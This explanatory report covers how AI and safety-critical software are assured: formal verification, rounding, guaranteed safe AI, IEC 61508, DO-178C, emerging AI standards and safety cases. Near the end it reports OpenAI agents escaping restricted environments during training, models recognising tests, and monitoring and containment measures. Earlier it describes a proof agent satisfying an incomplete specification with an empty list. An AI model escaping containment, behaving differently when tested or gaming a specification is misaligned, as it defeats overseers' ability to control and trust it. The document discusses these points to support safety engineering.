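Nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful answer" that a verifier could use. Engineers could train a second network to recognise harm and try to prove that it would never flag the assistant's answers. But this would only prove that the second network accepts those answers, including any harmful ones it fails to recognise.

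### Real numbers and computer numbers

Many verifiers use exact real-number arithmetic, whereas computers round. For example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 1, but the 32-bit floating-point arithmetic that many networks use gives 0, because it can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. The order of operations can therefore change the result, and two machines may calculate slightly different outputs from the same network.

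If a property holds only by a tiny margin, a proof that assumes real-number arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs. Earlier competitions between verifiers accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so two verifiers could give opposite answers and both count as correct, one for the original problem and the other for a looser version.

The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the region. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample counts against any verifier that claimed a proof. If the output breaks the property only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001, the verifier that found the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against the others. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because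 their own software rounds too.

Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, are designed to account for rounding. Engineers can also prove that the correct class scores at least 0.01 higher than every other class. They then have to show that rounding on the machine that will run the network can't eliminate that margin.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes building AI systems around guarantees about their effects on the world. The proposal has three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states what must not go wrong, and a verifier that shows the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee must be quantitative, such as a proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

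Suppose an insulin pump's specification requires a patient's blood sugar to stay at 4 units or above, and it is now 8. In the world model, one dose lowers blood sugar by 1.5 to 2.5 units. The verifier uses the larger figure and permits at most (8 − 4)/2.5 = 1.6 doses. The AI that proposes how much to give can be arbitrarily complex, because the verifier rejects any amount above this limit.

The most serious objection is that the world model may be wrong. If exercise makes each dose lower the patient's blood sugar by 4 units, 1.6 doses bring it down to 1.6, which is dangerous even though the proof remains valid. Under the proposal, the model should cover all relevant effects and, where feasible, overestimate them. If the model assumed an effect of 4 units per dose, the verifier would permit only one dose. That is safer during exercise, but on an ordinary day it may leave blood sugar too high.

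A second objection is that nobody can model the whole world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a complete model is unnecessary, because the detail required depends on the specification and on how people use the system. This reply is convincing for an insulin pump but much less so for a general assistant, whose actions include writing to people. To cover the relevant effects of a letter, the world model would have to predict how readers respond, and the specification would have to define which responses count as harm.

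AI might help to build the models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that can be formally analysed, and points to methods that measure how far a simplified model differs from the original. But Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe. Errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions, and can persist when the model is updated. An agent may also take actions that were rare in the data used to measure the error.

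The proposal is therefore strongest where engineers already have good models and a clear definition of harm. There, it extends the method used for the aircraft-loading planner, in which a simple program checks the plans of a complicated one. It doesn't yet offer a way to specify or model the behaviour of an assistant that people can ask to do almost anything.

### Proofs written by AI

Formal proof has always taken a lot of work. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, Vojdani (2026) identifies the effort of modelling as its main weakness, and also notes that language models make things up. Language models and formal proof still work well together, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, no matter who or what wrote it. Engineers can therefore let a language model try many times and keep a proof that passes.

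*Provably Safe AI*, a talk by an advocate of this approach, reports that AI succeeded 27% of the time with Lean, 44% with Rust and 82% with Dafny, three programming languages for which proof tools exist. These figures are comparable across languages only if the tasks were equally difficult. The speaker also describes a project to verify the messaging app Signal, which would be a far larger task than verifying a sorting routine.

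These tools mainly help with conventional code, including the filters and checking programs around an AI system, but they don't remove the exponential number of cases in a large network. AI can also write verifiers. Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create one called Vibecheck over two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its proofs are harder to trust than proofs that have passed an independent checker, because a fault in Vibecheck could make it report a proof that doesn't exist.

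When proofs become easier to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. *Provably-Correct Vibe Coding* (GasStationManager, 2025) describes a demonstration in which the user supplies a formal specification and an AI agent tries to write both the program and its proof. If the user specifies only that a sorting routine's output must be in order, the agent can write a routine that always returns an empty list and prove it correct. A human programmer would probably notice that the specification is incomplete, but an automatic search for any program with a valid proof may return the easiest one.

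The developer of the demonstration also planned to have AI translate ordinary descriptions into formal specifications. The user would then have to judge whether the translation matches what they meant, which may be difficult for someone who can't read the formal language. The user can test the specification before asking for a proof. For example, given the input 3, 1, 2, a sorting specification should accept 1, 2, 3 and reject an empty list, a list with a missing number and a list in the wrong order. Such tests can expose a bad specification, but only if somebody thinks of the wrong answers it should reject.

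## Meeting the standards for conventional and AI software

A standard specifies what a developer must do and what evidence an assessor will accept. Committees of engineers, companies and regulators write standards, and most are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory. The main standards for conventional software use all the methods described so far, but they differ on whether anyone can state a failure rate for software.

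### Targets in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. Its users set a system's required reliability according to the risk. For example, if the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate an explosion at most once in 5,000 years, the shutdown system may fail on no more than 1 in 500 demands.

The standard sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and 1 in 500 falls within SIL 2. Targets for systems that work continuously are set per hour instead. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the levels and the amount of failure-free operation that an annex to the standard gives for a claim at 95% confidence.

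| Level | Failures per demand | Demands without failure | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
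| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

These amounts are enough to show that a system meets the strict end of its band, and a tenth of each is enough for the lenient end.

The hours can also come from ordinary service, and the standard then calls the software "proven in use". The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* lists the conditions. The software must not change during those hours, the inputs and environment must match the intended use, and the oracle must detect every failure. The chapter concludes that these conditions make the guidance "all but inapplicable in most cases for software".

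A popular AI service could easily collect the hours. Five thousand copies running continuously would reach 3 million hours in 25 days, before the developer had much reason to change the model. But the service would fail the other conditions, because nobody checks every answer and the next customer may use it differently.

The annex is only advisory, and developers can meet a SIL without measuring how often their software fails. The standard lists techniques in tables and grades each one for every SIL. Developers must justify omitting any technique graded "highly recommended", as formal proof and statistical testing both are at SIL 4. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but its tables include no techniques designed for assuring a learned system.

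### Levels in DO-178C

Aviation regulators expect aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, assigns software a level instead of a share of that failure rate. The level depends on the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft, and it determines how many objectives the developer has to meet and how thoroughly the tests must cover the code.

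| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | None | 0 | None |

The standard explicitly warns, in a passage quoted by Daniels and Tudor, that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate. It also offers no guidance on predicting failure rates from features of the development process, on the ground that the results of the available methods did not deserve confidence.

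The supplement DO-333 lets developers replace some reviews and tests with mathematical proof. A proof doesn't execute code, so the ordinary coverage measures don't apply. Developers instead have to show that their proofs cover every requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code does nothing beyond those requirements. They still run some tests on the real processor, because a proof about the source code may not hold for the compiled program.

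Two other standards describe methods without setting a target. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 defines the concepts, process and documents of software testing, along with techniques for designing tests, such as testing at boundaries and measuring branch coverage. IEEE 1633 is a recommended practice for reliability estimation, from building an operational profile to fitting a growth model and deciding when to release. A customer can write either into a contract, but the parties must still agree on how much coverage or reliability is enough.

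### Evidence about the process instead of the product

The highest safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508 require failure rates too low for testing to confirm, as Littlewood and Strigini showed. Assessors therefore accept evidence about how developers worked, on the reasoning that careful requirements, reviews and tests leave fewer faults, and that more dangerous systems need more of this care. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish what failure rate any list of techniques will achieve. Nobody has shown that software developed with the techniques for SIL 4 fails a tenth as often as software developed with those for SIL 3.

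A National Research Council committee explained in its 2007 report that a good production process is weaker evidence of quality for software than for bolts. A factory makes thousands of identical bolts, so inspectors can test a sample and infer the quality of the rest, but software developers seldom make the same product twice. A better process can lead to better software, but the committee judged the correlation too weak to serve as evidence of dependability. It warned of a culture in which producers follow a standard and then claim the result is dependable, without direct evidence about the product.

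Jackson, who based his article on that report, gives two examples. Microsoft believed that getting Common Criteria security certification for its operating systems cost more than its own precautions and was far less effective. In 2001, a certified radiotherapy machine in Panama gave patients fatal overdoses because of poorly engineered software. One such accident doesn't prove that certification is useless, since nobody knows how many accidents certification has prevented. More broadly, Jackson complains that nobody collects the data that could settle the matter. American authorities record every fatal car accident, but no agency investigates software failures in the same way.

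Direct evidence from operation has weaknesses too. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a counter that returns to zero after 65,535 runs, which causes it to pass 65,535 tests in a row and fail the next. Another program mishandles leap days. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. They also point out that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives no evidence about the second hour.

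These are good reasons to check what happened during the hours being counted, but weaker reasons to prefer process evidence, because a developer who forgot about leap days could complete every step in DO-178C and still not test for them. Regulators who accept process evidence don't always think it is enough. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European aviation agency EASA does not accept a careful process as the only protection against an error that disables all of an aircraft's flight controls.

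A good process can also produce software that correctly implements the wrong requirement. In 1993, an Airbus landed at Warsaw in heavy wind and skidded on the wet runway. Its software was designed to block reverse thrust unless the landing gear on both sides was compressed, which the designers took to mean that the aircraft was on the ground. Reverse thrust was delayed by nine seconds, and the aircraft ran off the runway and hit an embankment. The National Research Council notes that the software met its specification flawlessly.

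### Tracing a controller and a neural network

For levels A to C, DO-178C requires every piece of source code to be traceable to a low-level requirement, one detailed enough for a programmer to write code from it directly. For the fuel warning that appears below 600 kilograms, the low-level requirements might be:

- Read each tank's gauge ten times a second.
- If a reading is below 600 kilograms, show LOW FUEL.
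- If a gauge returns no reading, show GAUGE FAULT.

A reviewer matches each line of code to one of these requirements. Suppose one line turns the warning off while the aircraft climbs, and no requirement calls for it. A programmer may have added it because fuel moves to the back of the tank in a climb and sets off false alarms. The team must either delete the line or write a requirement for it, which gives other engineers a chance to object.

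If the reviewer overlooks the line, coverage may still reveal it. The testers write their tests from the requirements, none of which mentions climbing. If no test simulates a climb, the line never runs and the coverage tool lists it as unexecuted. Coverage is useful here mainly because it finds code that no requirement calls for.

Suppose the developers replace the simple gauge reading with a neural network of 10,000 parameters that estimates the fuel in each tank from the gauges and the aircraft's speed and angle. The code that runs the network is a short loop, and every line is easy to trace to a requirement to do the network's arithmetic. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give 100% coverage. The developers have complied, but this is no evidence that the network's estimates are accurate, because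 the same code would run whatever the network had learned.

Developers cannot make the parameters comply in any useful sense. Suppose parameter 4,217 is 0.031. It affects the estimate in climbs, turns and level flight, so its value does not follow from any particular requirement. The developers could write a requirement that parameter 4,217 shall be 0.031 and trace the value to it. But they would have copied that requirement from the network, so it would repeat any error in the value.

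Such a copied requirement has one legitimate use. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then rewrite it for the small computer on board. A precise description of the trained network lets them check that the rewritten version gives the same results.

If the network has learned to overestimate the fuel during a climb, inspecting the code will not reveal the error. Testers can find it only by including climbs for which they know the true amount of fuel. Assurance therefore depends on the data rather than the code, and someone has to show that the data include enough climbs.

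### How aviation is adapting

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), an analysis by the committee that is writing the new aviation standard, examined why the existing standards can't be relied on for AI. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed the committee in 2019. EUROCAE opened a draft of the new standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, for comment on 1 August 2025 (EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025)). The committee was then aiming to publish it in June 2026, according to its presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

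According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft adds a second cycle of requirements, design and verification for the learned part. This cycle also covers the quality of the data and the choice of training, validation and test sets. The existing standards still apply to the code that runs the network. The first edition covers only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EUROCAE planned a separate document for June 2027 on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions.

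The dispute over process and product has reappeared in this work. The American regulator, the FAA, objects that the draft focuses on development rather than evaluation of the finished system. It expects applicants to set requirements for properties of the trained model, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. For the fuel estimator, an applicant might promise an error below 20 kilograms on 99.9% of flights and would then have to demonstrate it. EASA's guidance also calls for a measurable limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data.

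The FAA has agreed on a method of approval for at least one neural network, which Collins Aerospace built to recommend cruising altitudes. The company described the network, the conditions it was meant for, its training data and its test results. Because the pilot makes the decision, the software is level D, for which DO-178C requires neither code coverage nor tracing to low-level requirements. The agreement is evidence that regulators will consider a learned system, but it doesn't solve the problem of the 10,000 parameters.

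### Standards and guidance for other AI systems

Outside aviation, the closest equivalent to a conventional testing standard is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (TS 42119-2, November 2025), which applies the 29119 series to AI. Testers identify what could go wrong and then choose tests to match. For example, if the tumour classifier might fail on a new scanner, they should test it on images from that scanner.

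The final draft had sections on testing data quality, testing models, measuring coverage and checking knowledge-based systems without running them (ISO/IEC). Other parts of the series cover red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and systems that generate text. A tester can use these documents to organise the work, but not to determine which answer to a patient's question is correct.

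ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, distinguishes three uses of AI: as part of a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. As a technical report, it gives information and advice. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements for the same three uses, alongside the existing safety standards (DIN's *Artificial intelligence*). It was still unfinished on 11 April 2026, when the comment period on a committee draft of its third part closed (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*).

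The second of those uses is the most promising, because it can meet a strict target with a mediocre AI system. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby analysed an arrangement with two channels. Channel A does the work and may be complicated. Channel B is so simple that it might contain no faults at all, and it only has to put the system into a safe state when A fails dangerously. The probability that the whole system fails on a demand is at most

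C + (1 − C) × A × B

C is the probability that something disables both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. A is the probability that channel A fails, and B is the probability that channel B contains any fault. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives an example with C at 1 in 100,000 and A and B at 1 in 1,000 each, which results in 0.000011, or about 1 in 91,000.

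If channel A were a neural network that failed ten times as often, the result would rise only to about 1 in 50,000. If it failed a tenth as often, the result would fall only to about 1 in 99,000, because almost all the remaining risk comes from C. Looking for ways both channels could fail together is then more valuable than improving the network. The method also requires a safe state, such as shutdown for a chemical plant, and a reliable way to detect that A has failed. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and no simple program can detect that a chat assistant has given bad medical advice.

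ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends existing vehicle safety standards to AI. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, then argue, with evidence, that the component meets them. It does not set a single acceptable error rate for tasks such as recognising pedestrians.

NIST, the American standards institute, issued guidance in 2026 on the statistics of AI evaluations. The uncertainty in a score depends on what the score is meant to measure. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, 80% is its exact score on those questions in that run. As an estimate of its accuracy on all similar questions, 80% is typically off by about four percentage points. Reporting this uncertainty makes comparisons between models less misleading, but someone still has to decide what accuracy is acceptable.

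The European Union's AI Act is different because it is law. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, start in December 2027. Developers of these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and declare the accuracy in the instructions. The Act gives no figure, but European standards bodies are writing standards to fill in the detail. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to such a standard, developers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Developers may also show compliance another way.

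| Document | Status | Binding? | Measurable criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Published November 2025 | No | Coverage measures; developers choose targets according to risk |
| TR 5469 | Published January 2024 | No | None required |
| TS 22440 | Committee draft in April 2026 | No | Not final |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Only if a contract or regulator requires it | Targets that developers derive for their own system |
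| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026 | Only if regulators adopt it | Performance requirements for each system |
| NIST guidance | Issued in 2026 | No | Methods for measuring uncertainty, but no pass mark |
| EU AI Act | In force; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Yes | Accuracy that the developer declares |
| Standards for the AI Act | In preparation | No, but following them gives a presumption of compliance | Not final |

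None of the finished documents contains a general failure rate comparable to a SIL. This is reasonable, since an acceptable error rate for a film recommendation would be unacceptable for an insulin pump. But developers then have to propose their own criteria, and assessors need a way to judge whether the criteria and evidence are good enough.

### Arguing from evidence to a claim

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers choose their own techniques but must explain why the results support the claim.

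Take the agent that issues refunds. Its developers might claim that no customer can receive more than $100 a day without a person's approval. They could support this with three narrower claims:

- The filter blocks every refund that would take a customer's daily total above $100. The evidence is a mathematical proof.
- The agent has no way to pay a refund except through the filter. The evidence is a review of its permissions, together with attempts to get around them.
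- The filter in service is the one that the engineers proved correct. The evidence is the record of how they built and installed it.

The third claim relies on process evidence, but for a specific purpose that an assessor can check. The argument also assumes that each customer has one account. If someone opens ten accounts, the agent can pay them $1,000 a day even though all three narrower claims are true. The developers must enforce the assumption or weaken the main claim.

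The National Research Council recommended this approach in 2007, under the name "dependability case". It wanted developers to state explicit claims, produce evidence for them and employ people with enough expertise to choose the methods. The confidence required could differ from one property to another. A railway signal might be allowed to show "stop" wrongly once in 10,000 hours, because that only causes delays, but to show "go" wrongly only once in 100 million hours, because that could kill people.

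The committee thought that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth as much as building it, so that outsiders could afford to check it. It also warned that developers usually can't construct a convincing case after they have finished the system. They have to keep the design simple from the start so that they can argue for its dependability. This is difficult for developers who begin with a large neural network.

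A case also has to change when its assumptions fail. In one of the committee's examples, a protection system is allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands, on the assumption that it receives at most ten demands a year, which would mean one failure in a century. If it actually receives 100 a year, it would fail once a decade, and the committee would take it out of service or protect it in some other way until someone had reconsidered the case.

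### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case before they train a frontier model (one of the most capable) by reinforcement learning. The proposal followed several incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped from restricted environments during training or evaluation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposal's three parts: training models to behave as intended, containing them and monitoring what they do. Monitoring would include an alert that can automatically pause a run.

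Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account (IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*).

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its proposal covered reinforcement learning but not the model's later use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced.

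The containment part of such a case resembles the argument about the refund filter, because engineers can list the ways out of an environment and test each one. A claim that the model itself will behave well is much harder to support, because the evidence comes largely from tests, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI proposed tracking how often models do this and blocking progress when the rate passes a threshold, which would at least give reviewers something to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he didn't know whether the full proposal would be enough, but that it would be far better than current practice.

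### The danger of arguing for a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will naturally collect reasons why it is, rather than look for ways it could kill someone.

The crash of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 supports her objection. It caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, but they missed the danger. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway.

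A list of prescribed techniques might not have done better, since people can also complete a checklist without thinking. But that failure shows that a written argument is only as good as the effort somebody makes to refute it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend that developers search for "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they resolved each one. For the refund agent, one defeater is that a customer could have ten accounts.

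A reviewer with no stake in the result is more likely to look for such reasons. Under OpenAI's proposal, any one manager can veto a run. But the managers all work for the company that wants the model, and if they share a mistaken assumption, none of them has a reason to use the veto.
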